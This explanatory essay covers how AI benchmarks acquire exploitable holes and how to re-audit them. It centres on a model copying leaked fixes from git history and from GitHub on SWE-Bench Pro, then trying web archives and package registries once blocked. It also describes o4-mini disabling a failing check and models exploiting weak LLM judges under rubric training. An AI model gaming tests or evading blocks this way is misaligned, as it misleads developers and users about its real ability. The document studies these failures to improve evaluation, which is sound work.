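# Re-auditing AI evaluations after models have been optimized against them

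## What is a re-audit of an evaluation, and what prompts one?

An evaluation of an AI model is a set of tasks with a fixed way of running the model on them and scoring the result. A benchmark is an evaluation that its makers publish so that others can use it to compare models. While building an evaluation, designers check that the tasks are solvable, that each task's reference solution (its known correct answer) gets full credit, and that the models available at the time behave roughly as expected. A re-audit is a new check of the same evaluation that uses the behaviour of models that came after the design.

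People re-audit an evaluation because models change while the evaluation stays the same. A later model may have been trained in a way that favoured whatever scored well, or it may just be better at using a computer. Either way, it will try things the designers never saw a model try. Some of these get credit without showing the skill the designers wanted to test, and others are correct answers that the scoring rejects.

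### The jump at Poolside

A sudden rise on a single benchmark can prompt a re-audit, as in a case from May 2026 at Poolside, a company that trains models to write software. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026), three members of its evaluations team, describe finding that a training run for a model called Laguna M.1 had gained 20% over a weekend on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark. (They do not say whether the gain was 20 percentage points, from about 44%, or a relative 20%, from about 53%.) The new score of about 64% would have put the model first on the public leaderboard, above much bigger and more mature ones. The team became suspicious because no other benchmark showed a matching rise.

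The run used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. The score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for what the developers want, which here is the ability to repair and extend software.

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the company Scale AI, builds its tasks from real changes to software projects. Programmers save their work as a series of commits, each a snapshot of the project with a record of what changed. The team looked for consecutive commits in which the newer one fixed a bug or added a feature. The older commit became the starting point of the task. The team split the difference between the two commits into the new tests, which they kept for grading, and everything else, which became the reference solution. The model receives the older version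 of the project and a written description of what needs doing, but not the new tests, and has to produce the change itself. It passes if the tests that failed before the real fix now succeed and the tests that succeeded before still do.

There are 1,865 such tasks from 41 projects. Scale AI published 731 of them, and a SWE-Bench Pro score usually means a score on these. Another 276 come from startups' private code, and Scale AI is holding back the remaining 858 to check later whether developers have fitted their models to the public ones. The tasks are fairly large, with reference solutions averaging 107 lines across four files. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 43.6% of the public set, the best result that Deng and colleagues report.

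The problem at Poolside was that each task's packaged copy of the project still contained the real fix. The copy had been reset to the older commit, but it kept the project's history up to the day the copy was made. In one attempt that Adams and colleagues reproduce, the model searched the history for changes related to the task, found the commit that solved it, wrote that this was exactly what it needed, and displayed the commit in full.

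Deng and colleagues had worked hard to keep the answers out of models' training data. They took their public tasks only from projects under licences that discourage companies from training on the code, and they bought private code for the commercial set. But these precautions don't prevent a model from finding an answer that is supplied with the task.

### What to call the parts

The grader is whatever turns a model's output into a score. In SWE-Bench Pro it is a suite of tests. Elsewhere it may be a script, a person or another language model, called an LLM judge. For open-ended answers, the grader usually works from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. The harness is the software and environment in which the model makes its attempt and the grader runs. A transcript is the full record of the model's actions and observations in one attempt.

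The tests at Poolside passed copied fixes because a copied fix works as well as an original one. The fault was in the harness, which gave the model more than the designers intended. A hole is any place in an evaluation where the score doesn't match the designers' intent. An unearned pass is an attempt that gets credit without showing the ability under test. Reward hacking is raising the score by exploiting a hole instead of doing the task.

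A grader can also produce a false failure by rejecting a correct attempt. Deng and colleagues foresaw one kind, in which a model writes correct code but gives a function a different name from the one the tests look for. They added the expected names to the task description where needed, but some tests that reject correct work remained.

Reward hacking and unearned passes overlap but are not the same. A model can try to exploit a hole and fail, or read something it should not have seen and get no help from it. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its own transcripts from SWE-bench Verified, an older relative of SWE-Bench Pro, and found that the model Opus 4 had looked at commits from after the starting point, but never at the one that held the answer. An auditor has to decide whether to count such cases. Adams and colleagues say they had not yet settled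 whether to flag every attempt or only the successful ones.

CAISI sorts the unearned passes it found into two kinds. "Solution contamination" happens when the model accesses information that improperly reveals the answer, as in the Poolside case. "Grader gaming" happens when the model produces something that scores well without fulfilling the spirit of the task. In an example of grader gaming from SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that made an internal check in the program fail. It switched the check off, and the tests passed. Better tests would have caught this but not a copied fix, so the two kinds call for different repairs to the evaluation.

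### Why closing the hole was not enough

Poolside removed the later history from its copies of the tasks. The team then read more transcripts and found that the model had started looking for the project on GitHub, the site that hosts most public software, where anyone can see the finished fix. They tried blocking GitHub, which helped on SWE-bench-type benchmarks. But parts of the harness needed the site to install software, and a programmer may legitimately read the source code of another project that the work depends on. The model also tried web archives, a rival hosting site, and the registries from which programmers download finished packages, though not all of these attempts worked.

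Cutting off internet access would stop this, but Adams and colleagues do not consider it a general solution. Many benchmarks include tasks that need the network, such as downloading a video. Coding agents also search the web for their users, so a test without web search measures something else. Adams and colleagues conclude that benchmark design alone cannot fix the problem as long as the model has network access, because a leaked solution will always exist somewhere.

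Their account omits the number of unearned passes and Laguna M.1's score after the repair, so readers cannot tell how much of the weekend's gain was real. The general pattern still has good independent support. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose training tasks had the later commits removed from the start. In the later stages of training, the model still found new routes, such as reconnecting the local copy to GitHub or downloading the history again. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models took answers from leftovers of the build process, installed copies of the project under repair, and a second source directory, none of which required a network. Online lookup can also be far more common than use of the history. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain examined 731 attempts by Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro and found online lookup in 57% and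 use of the history in 9%.

The Qwen developers are more optimistic than Poolside about the remedy. They blocked any action that combined a link to a code repository with a network command, and told the model why. After reading transcripts, they report that reward hacking had effectively disappeared. That may be true for the routes they knew about, but a rule based on repository links might not block downloads from a package registry, which Poolside observed.

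### A known flaw that waited for its models

The problem had come up before May 2026. The original SWE-bench, from which SWE-Bench Pro takes its method, consists of 2,294 reported problems from 12 Python projects, and SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 that people checked by hand. In July 2025 an engineer at Epoch AI, a research institute that runs many benchmarks, was trying to make the packaged tasks smaller. The project histories took up a lot of the space, and he asked in passing whether the tasks should include them at all. It seemed fair to include past history, which a human developer would have, but not later history. The scripts that built the tasks returned each project to an earlier state and removed its link to GitHub, but he thought that later commits might still be reachable, and that "a sophisticated cheating model" could in theory use them. He thought this was unlikely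 to be a problem with the models of the time but possible with future ones.

He also left the histories in, because Epoch AI wanted its packages to match what the original scripts produced so that scores would stay comparable. That was a reasonable decision, and it shows how a flaw can remain in an evaluation after someone has noticed it.

Then models began to use the flaw. When users reported this to the SWE-bench team, a maintainer said publicly that the flaw had escaped notice partly because it seemed to affect only more recent models, and suggested that these might have learned the behaviour in the last stages of their training. The team had read many transcripts over the years, so this impression deserves some weight, but they had made only a quick search of the old transcripts and had no automatic way of checking them. The maintainers removed the later commits from the packages.

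The fix did not spread far on its own. Someone reported the same flaw in SWE-Bench Pro in 2025, and Poolside still ran into it in May 2026. Adams and colleagues then found it in Multi-SWE-bench, in the build scripts of SWE-PolyBench (whose published packages were clean) and, in a milder form, in SWE-bench Multilingual. They sent corrections to Scale AI and other maintainers. In August 2026, *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) still altered the official SWE-Bench Pro package to keep the answers out of reach. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* did the same, and warned that the official copies distributed with Harbor, a widely used harness, might remain unpatched. Jain notes that the copies used for his own measurements predated the SWE-bench fix. Two scores reported under the same benchmark name may therefore come from different versions of the harness and may not be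 comparable.

### Where the pressure comes from

Optimization pressure is anything that favours outputs because they score well. The most direct form is training on the score. If the reward depends only on whether the tests pass, a copied fix and an original one get the same reward, and whichever the model produces more reliably will become more common. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which the developers trained the model Qwen3-32B on SWE-bench tasks that still had the flaw. They tracked its attempts to reach the later history by counting telltale commands in the transcripts, which gives little information about how many attempts succeeded. The Laguna run is probably a similar case, although Adams and colleagues do not say which tasks it trained on.

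A developer can optimize a model against an evaluation without training on it, by repeatedly keeping the version with the highest score. If one version solves 46% of the tasks honestly, and another solves 40% honestly and looks up the answers to a further 15%, the developer will keep the second because it scores 55%. Had nobody at Poolside questioned the 64%, that version of Laguna M.1 would have looked like the one to build on. Adjusting a system until its score rises has the same effect, and is normal practice. The Qwen developers, for example, describe tuning their model in response to the results of in-house benchmarks.

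The remaining source is ability gained elsewhere. A model that has become good at searching, running programs and navigating unfamiliar systems can use those skills on an old evaluation, even if its developers have never looked at its score there. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, points out that letting a model write and run code opens many new unintended ways to solve a task. Poolside's post gives an example from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. One task asks the model to extract the moves of a computer game from a video, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 searched for the recorded run on a website for speedrunners, people who race to finish games. Terminal-Bench tasks do not come from public code repositories, so no history flaw was involved. It is impossible to tell from the transcript whether OpenAI had trained the model on anything similar, and outsiders generally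 have to guess what pressure led to a closed model's behaviour.

How people discover an exploit depends on the source of the optimization pressure. Training can spread an exploit through a large share of attempts within days, which makes the score implausible, as happened at Poolside. An exploit that a capable model uses only now and then won't noticeably change the score. CAISI found OpenAI's o3 succeeding by looking up newer code in two of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, about 0.4%, too few to notice in the headline score. It found them by reviewing old transcripts collected for other purposes, partly because of reports from other users. So a re-audit may begin with an implausible score, someone else's discovery, or a question that occurs to someone working on the harness for an unrelated reason, as with the Epoch AI engineer.

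### When looking something up is cheating

Another of Poolside's transcripts is harder to judge than one in which the model copies the actual fix. A Terminal-Bench 2.0 task called path-tracing-reverse concerns path tracing, a method of producing realistic images by simulating light. The model looked for similar problems and found smallpt on a programmer's own website. Smallpt is a small path tracer that had inspired the task, but it was not a copy of the solution. Adams and colleagues decline to call this cheating outright, because relating a new problem to a similar one that somebody has solved is a central skill in software engineering.

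Definitions of cheating differ somewhat. CAISI defines evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is supposed to measure and how its designers implemented it, in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement". By this definition, the smallpt lookup is acceptable if the task tests whether a model can get a path tracer working by ordinary means, but not if it tests whether the model can work one out alone, so the designers have to say which they intend. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) instead ranks kinds of reward hacking by how far they depart from what an engineer could legitimately access. It ranks reading later commits included in an ordinary copy of the project lowest, because engineers often inspect project histories.

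The two standards differ on the flaw that started the Poolside case. Reading the history is a minor offence under the engineer's-reach standard but a clear one under CAISI's, because in real work the fix for an unsolved bug does not exist yet and no engineer could look it up. CAISI's definition seems more useful for judging a score, since a reader of the leaderboard wants to know whether the model can fix bugs that nobody has fixed, and how innocent the lookup seemed makes no difference to that. The engineer's-reach standard is better suited to judging the model's conduct, where it matters whether the model used a routine command or dug through storage that engineers seldom touch.

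Poolside wrote the definition of cheating into the task by adding a sentence to the SWE-Bench Pro instructions that forbade using online solutions or task-specific hints, or copying from elsewhere in the project's history. Applied literally to Terminal-Bench, that wording would probably allow smallpt, which is a general program and not a hint for this task. In early tests on a version of the model that was especially prone to reward hacking, the sentence reduced the behaviour but did not end it. Adams and colleagues also value the sentence because it makes clear what counts as cheating, so they can fairly penalize the model for it.

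## Why do checks at design time miss holes that later models find?

Poolside wrote its rule against copying after its team had watched a model copy. Evaluation designers work earlier, with outputs from older models or with none, and they can miss a hole for four separate reasons. The exploit may be too rare to appear in the outputs they read. Selection for high scores may later make a rare exploit common. The models they test may be unable to carry out the exploit. The designers may not yet have decided that the exploit would be wrong.

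### Rare exploits

Suppose one output in 1,000 exploits a hole and a reviewer reads 500 outputs. The chance that none of them exploits the hole is 0.999 to the power of 500, or about 61%. The reviewer would need to read about 3,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one exploit.

This assumes that the exploits are spread evenly across tasks, which often understates the chance of missing them. If only one task in 100 has the hole, and 10% of the outputs on that task exploit it, the overall rate is still one in 1,000. But a reviewer who reads 50 outputs from each of ten tasks will miss the exploit about 90% of the time, because usually none of the ten tasks has the hole.

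Real rates can be much lower. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) sampled 174,760 answers to maths problems from a small language model. They searched for 14 families of worthless answers that LLM judges sometimes accept as correct, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:", and found 19 such answers, or about one in 9,200. Someone reading 500 of the sampled answers would see none of these about 95% of the time.

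*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a better method than reading and counting. For each question, it estimates the probability that a model's answer would show a particular behaviour, even if most sampled answers did not. Much of the risk comes from the few questions with the highest probabilities. These probabilities grow predictably as the set of questions gets larger, so the top ten in a small set can be used to forecast the worst cases in a large one. Forecasts for 90,000 questions based on 900 came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time for misuse, such as giving instructions for a dangerous chemical. The method might also work for exploits, but someone has to name the behaviour before anyone can estimate its probability.

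### Selection by the score

An exploit that is rare among all outputs may be common among the outputs that pass. Let p be the chance that an attempt passes legitimately and q the chance that it passes through an exploit. The share of passes that come from the exploit is q/(p + q). In the table, q stays at one in 1,000 while the task gets harder with each row. The numbers are illustrative.

| Chance of an honest pass (p) | Unearned share of passes | Attempts per pass, on average |
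|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 5 |
| 0.01 | 9% | 91 |
| 0.001 | 50% | 500 |
| 0.0001 | 91% | 909 |

The same exploit accounts for a negligible share of passes on the easiest task and nearly all of them on the hardest, so it distorts results on hard tasks first. People rely on those tasks to tell the best models apart.

Retrying increases the share of passes that are unearned. If a model attempts one task from the top row and one from the bottom, once each, about 1% of the expected passes are unearned, because nearly all passes come from the easy task. If the model keeps trying until it passes both, the figure is 46%, because the hard task now contributes as many passes as the easy one. The share of unearned passes within each task stays the same.

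Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured something close to this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, using HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems. They collected programs that passed the original tests and ran them on much larger test suites. The weaker the model, the more of its passing programs failed the larger suite. For some weak models, even the programs that passed the original tests were right less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so no amount of retrying could match it. When they also penalized each wrong program that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten. Most of these programs were probably ordinary buggy code that passed because the tests were limited, but the same arithmetic applies to attempts to cheat.

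The formula contains q as well as p, and q can rise with ability, so the higher p of stronger models does not show that they are safe.

### What training adds

Choosing among outputs leaves the model as it was, while training on the score changes p and q themselves. Developers often train a model to raise its average reward while penalising it for moving too far from where it started. The penalty uses the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Write y for an output, π0(y) for the probability that the starting model produces it, r(y) for its reward, and β for the strength of the penalty. The best possible trained model under this objective is

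π*(y) = π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives this by treating the starting model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence. A direct check is also short. For any model π, the average reward minus the penalty equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so nothing does better than π*.

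Let δ be the reward for an exploit minus the reward for an honest pass. Training multiplies the ratio of exploits to honest passes by exp(δ/β). If a test suite gives both a reward of 1, δ is zero and the ratio does not change. In the top row of the table, 0.5% of passes are unearned both before and after training.

That is only limited reassurance, because training also makes passes more common. On the hardest task in the table, the starting model passes about once in 900 attempts, and one in 1,000 of its outputs is an exploit. After training with a weak penalty, the model passes nearly every time, and 91% of its outputs are exploits, although the grader never preferred them to honest work.

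If the grader does score the exploit higher than a real solution, most passes can become unearned even on easy tasks. Suppose the exploit earns half a point more and β is 0.05, so that δ/β = 10. The odds of an unearned pass are then multiplied by exp(10), or about 22,000, and the unearned share in the top row rises from 0.5% to 99%. Such an advantage could come from partial credit, or from a bonus for short or fast solutions. These numbers are illustrative too. Training rarely reaches the optimum, and developers often use little or no KL penalty, so the formula is more a guide to the direction of change than a forecast.

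*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) examines how ordinary training departs from the formula. The researchers trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems, using a grader that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each. They kept the number of grading errors fixed and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. At the start, about 13% of the rewarded answers were wrong. After training, that share fell to 2.5% when every problem had its own accepted wrong answer, but rose to 16% when all 64 shared one.

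This happens because all the problems train the same parameters. Each problem that accepts a wrong answer makes the model more likely to give that answer on every problem, and each problem that rejects it makes the model less likely to. The effect vanished when each problem had its own parameters. The 16% figure is uncertain because the ten runs varied widely and half ended below the starting 13%. At the next larger step size, though, the share rose in all ten runs, by 60 percentage points on average. Larger models may behave differently, but it seems likely that an exploit that works on many tasks, such as reading a project's history, gets reinforced on all of them, while a model may never learn to exploit a mistake in one task's tests.

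A grader that accepts only 1% of wrong outputs overall may still accept a particular exploit every time, so the low average doesn't protect against that exploit. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) warns that GRPO, a popular training method that compares each output with others on the same task, amplifies whatever the grader accepts. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) is more hopeful about imperfect graders. In its model, training drives wrong outputs towards zero as long as the grader accepts correct outputs more often than wrong ones, and grader errors slow learning without changing the end result. But the model treats all wrong outputs as one group with one acceptance rate, so it doesn't cover an exploit that the grader accepts far more often than other wrong outputs.

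In experiments, training sometimes leads a model to exploit a weak judge and sometimes doesn't. Lyu and colleagues' small model produced the worthless answers so rarely that 300 steps of training against a weak judge did not bring them out. They then made these answers more frequent by mixing some into an earlier stage of training. After that, the model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems (which it had originally solved about 17% of the time) and in none of 12 runs on easy ones (about 76%). GRPO gives a pass more weight when the other attempts on the same task fail, so a lucky exploit gets more weight on a hard problem.

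*Countdown-Code* (2026) used a test environment with one reward for training and a true reward used only for measurement. Only two of eight models learned to hack the training reward unprompted. When earlier training had included examples of hacking, some models went from almost no hacking to hacking in 80–90% of outputs within 100 steps, but Llama 3.1 8B never learned to hack. A model's starting rate of hacking is a poor guide to how quickly it learns to hack. In *SimHack* (2026), a model that hacked more often before training could take much longer to reach a 50% hacking rate than a model that had hardly hacked.

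### Strategies beyond an older model's reach

This all assumes that q is small but above zero, and for some exploits and some models it is zero or effectively zero. When Poolside blocked GitHub, its model tried web archives and package registries instead. A model that could not use a command line or search the web could not have done this, so reading ten times as many of its outputs would not have revealed the exploit. A reviewer who sees only the outputs cannot tell whether a model is unable to carry out an exploit or very rarely tries it.

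Extrapolating from weaker models does not solve this problem. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) describes agents trained on deliberately flawed rewards in simulated environments. In one environment, the agent set policy during an epidemic, and its proxy reward counted infections and the severity of social distancing but left out political cost. As the models got larger, the proxy reward rose and the true reward fell, sometimes suddenly. A designer who tested only models too small to show the drop would have had no reason to distrust the proxy reward.

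*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) recounts another case, in which a simulated running robot learned to cartwheel and did so much better than earlier agents that it broke the simulator. The paper also notes that reward hacking appeared in five of the nine settings in the epidemic study, so a flawed reward does not always lead to it. These were small agents in artificial worlds, and the sizes at which their behaviour changed do not apply to language models, but they show that the change can be abrupt.

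### Criteria that change when people see outputs

Sometimes a reviewer looks at an output and does not mark it down because they have not yet worked out what they object to. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this criteria drift. They built a tool that suggests criteria for judging a language model's outputs, asks the user to mark some outputs good or bad, and picks automatic checks that agree with those marks. Nine practitioners tried it on the task of extracting the names of people and things from tweets.

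Five of the nine participants wanted new criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output. Five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two, for example, began by failing any answer that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the answers varied, they wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. One participant had not considered whether a name taken from a hashtag should count until some outputs kept the hashtag symbol and others dropped it. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said.

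Shankar and colleagues think the participants' criteria would not have settled down with a few more hours, because they were changing in response to the particular outputs, so a new model that behaves differently would set off more changes. They compare this to teachers revising a marking scheme after reading students' answers. The study was small, with one task and short sessions, and it did not involve models trained to exploit anything. Still, the smallpt case follows the same pattern, since few designers would think to ask whether a Terminal-Bench task permits using a similar program from the web before a model did it.

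The participants who accepted "most" in place of "all" lowered their standard to fit what the model produced. This may have been sensible if the original standard was needlessly strict, or they may have got used to the model's mistakes. Someone re-auditing an evaluation faces the same question and can't settle it by looking at more outputs.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens when someone optimizes a measure M in place of a goal G.

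In the regressional variant, M is G plus random noise. Selecting the highest M selects partly for high G and partly for lucky noise, so the selected option's G is predictably lower than its M. This happens with any imperfect measure, but a higher M still means a higher G on average.

In the extremal variant, optimization leads to cases unlike those in which people first observed the relationship. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low above the speed it was built for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because the change in behaviour is sharp and may come with little warning. An exploit that only a later model can carry out is an example of this variant.

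In the causal variant, someone acts on the measure and breaks its link with the goal, as when a teacher raises marks without teaching anything. In the adversarial variant, another agent with its own aims breaks that link, often because the measure now determines its reward. o4-mini manipulated the measure in this way when it switched off a failing check to make the tests pass. The variants often occur together, so I don't think it matters much which one each exploit is sorted into.

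El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that how bad the result of optimizing a measure is depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the measure and the goal, meaning how likely very large gaps are. If large gaps are rare enough, further optimization may at worst be useless, but otherwise it can do harm. An unearned pass is a large gap because it gives full credit for no relevant work, and checking typical outputs gives little information about the tail.

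*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports the best-known measurements. A reward model is trained to predict which of two outputs people will prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, the study used one "gold-standard" reward model in place of people and trained smaller proxy models on its judgements. Optimizing outputs against a proxy raised their gold-standard scores at first and later lowered them. This happened with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

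For reinforcement learning, the gold score follows R(d) = d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. The curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1. Anyone who validates the proxy before that point sees quality and score rise together, with no sign of the later decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to methods without a separate reward model, though a quadratic in d fitted about as well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original work found no clear law for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. The experiments are now mainly of historical interest for this subject, because they describe smooth averages over a learned score, while a hole in a test suite is closer to all-or-nothing.

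### When is a proxy impossible to hack?

Skalse and colleagues asked whether a designer could avoid the problem by choosing a proxy with no holes. They call two rewards hackable if a change in the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) can raise the expected total of one while lowering that of the other.

Their example is a robot that can clean three rooms, all equally valuable to its owner. If the proxy reward covers only the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less to the owner. If it covers only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though it is worth less, so the proxy is hackable. So leaving something out of a reward is sometimes harmless.

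But this holds only if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. If it can also act at random, one policy might clean the attic half the time while another always cleans the kitchen. The two-room reward scores the first policy higher, even though it is worth half as much to the owner as the second.

Their main theorem extends this to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that one can nudge the probability of each action up or down independently. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them rates every policy the same. The proof relies on the fact that expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. Each reward thus has one direction in which it increases fastest, and if the directions for two rewards differ, some small step raises one and lowers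 the other. Considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible does not help, since these also contain an open set.

With a finite list of policies, by contrast, some useful imperfect proxy exists as long as the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds this condition, which was missing from the second theorem.

I take the theorem as a reason to presume that an evaluation has holes, but it gives no estimate of how much they matter. It assumes a finite number of states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. It does not strictly apply to a network with a fixed number of parameters, because such a network cannot adjust the probability of every possible output independently. Also, under the paper's definition, a single reversed pair of policies makes a reward hackable, however small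 the loss and however unlikely training is to find it. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

### Using the same test set again and again

A score can also become misleading without any exploit. Suppose a developer builds 100 versions of a model, each able to solve half of all tasks of some kind, and tests them all on the same 500. If their results are independent, the best version will score about 56%, but that version will score about 50% on new tasks. This is a simple case of regressional Goodhart.

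*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) addresses a harder version of this problem in machine learning competitions, where contestants use each score to design their next entry and gradually fit the hidden test data. The Ladder method announces a new score only when an entry beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin, which limits how much a contestant can learn from repeated tries.

In practice, the danger has been smaller than theory suggests, at least for image recognition. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two long-used collections of labelled pictures. The new sets followed the original procedures as closely as possible. Models ranked in almost exactly the same order on them, and each percentage point gained on the old sets corresponded to a gain of more than one point on the new. An earlier study, *Do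 CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), also concluded that tuning on the test set had not led to overfitting, but left open whether this would hold for other tasks such as language modelling.

This is good evidence against assuming that every old benchmark is worn out, but much weaker evidence about holes. An image classifier picks a label from a fixed list and can't search the web or edit the test. A new test set made by the old procedure will also have the same faults. If someone had built a second SWE-Bench Pro with the same scripts, it would have contained the later commits too, and the model rankings would probably have looked stable.

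### Were the holes visible all along?

Part of the reason is that designers did not look for holes that were in plain sight. The Epoch AI engineer noticed the history flaw before he had seen any model use it. Lyu and colleagues found, without needing a trained model, that one judge accepted a lone bracket as the correct answer to 63% of their audit problems. Designers can also apply selection without waiting for a later model, by reading the passes on the hardest tasks instead of a random sample of outputs. Unearned passes should be most concentrated there, although it may take hundreds of attempts to get a single pass on those tasks.

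People who find a flaw at design time may not know whether it will matter. Exploitation took hold in 12 of Lyu and colleagues' main runs, but in only six of those was the first exploited answer the one the judge accepted most often. They could identify the first exploit in all 12 runs by multiplying the judge's acceptance rate for each answer by how often the starting model produced it, which required information about the model as well as the judge. Even then, they predicted only the first exploit, and in several runs a second one later displaced it. They were also choosing among 14 kinds of answer that earlier researchers had catalogued, which is easier than discovering a new kind.

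A designer can inspect the harness and the tests directly, and this does find flaws before any model is able to exploit them. The designer then has to decide which of these possible problems are worth fixing.

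## What happens to a rubric while a model is trained against it?

A rubric is harder to inspect than a test suite because the score depends on both the criteria and how an LLM judge interprets them. The judge may credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or apply every criterion correctly while the rubric leaves out something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, Scale AI, May 2026) measured both problems while models were in training.

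### The rubrics and the reward

The rubrics came from *RubricHub* (2026), a dataset of about 110,000 questions, each with a rubric written by language models. According to *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), several models each draft a rubric for a question, a model merges the drafts, and a further step adds harder criteria that separate an exceptional answer from a merely correct one. Medical questions have over 30 criteria on average.

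*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) prints one of the shorter rubrics, for a question about the age at which children commonly get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. One of the rubric's 16 criteria requires the right age range, 1 to 4 years. Others require two medical synonyms to appear at least twice each, a section titled "Upper Age Limit", and a numbered list of three or more anatomical factors. Another two require a brief answer without unrelated detail, but a short correct answer would fail most of the 16 criteria.

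During training, the judge reads an answer together with the whole rubric and decides whether each criterion holds. Write w for a criterion's weight, which is negative if the criterion describes something undesirable, and g for the judge's decision (1 if the criterion holds, 0 if not). The reward is

R = [ Σ₊ w·g + Σ₋ |w|·(1 − g) ] / Σ |w|

where Σ₊ runs over the criteria with positive weights and Σ₋ over those with negative weights. An answer thus earns credit for having what the rubric wants and for lacking what it forbids. All the weights in this experiment were positive, so the reward was simply the share of the total weight that the judge credited.

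Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical questions and separately on 19,806 science questions. For each subject, they did one run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and one with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger model that costs more to run. The runs otherwise had the same settings.

A reference panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the same answers with the same rubrics. The panel had no influence on training. A criterion counted toward the panel's reward only when all three models accepted it. On answers from the untrained model, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects, and GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

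An error rate that seems tolerable across all criteria can be much higher among the credited ones. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of the medical criteria. But the panel's reward for the untrained model was only about 0.25, so roughly a third of GPT-4o-mini's credits were probably wrong before training began.

### The exploitation rate

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model at that stage, and tested it on the same 300 questions. They then looked at the criteria that the training judge credited at each checkpoint but not at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the share of these newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject.

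Suppose someone asks when they can run again after spraining an ankle, and the rubric has five criteria with a total weight of 20.

| Criterion | Weight | Judge, last checkpoint | Judge, this checkpoint | Panel, this checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says to wait until walking is painless | 4 | Yes | Yes | All accept |
| Says to see a doctor if the ankle can't bear weight | 3 | No | Yes | All accept |
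| Says why balance exercises help and how often to do them | 5 | No | Yes | All reject |
| Uses plain language | 2 | No | Yes | One accepts, two reject |
| Names three warning signs | 6 | No | No | All reject |

The judge has newly credited criteria with a combined weight of 10. The whole panel rejects the criterion about balance exercises, which has a weight of 5, so the exploitation rate is 5/10, or 50%. The criterion about plain language doesn't count as exploited, because one panel member accepts it. The judge's reward has risen from 4/20 to 14/20. If the panel, like the judge, accepted only the first criterion at the previous checkpoint, the panel's reward has risen from 4/20 to 7/20. In the experiment, the weights are added up over all 300 questions before the division.

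With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run under GPT-4o-mini using versions of the model with 14 and 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion. The rate again started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points, so increasing the model's size within this range did not reduce exploitation.

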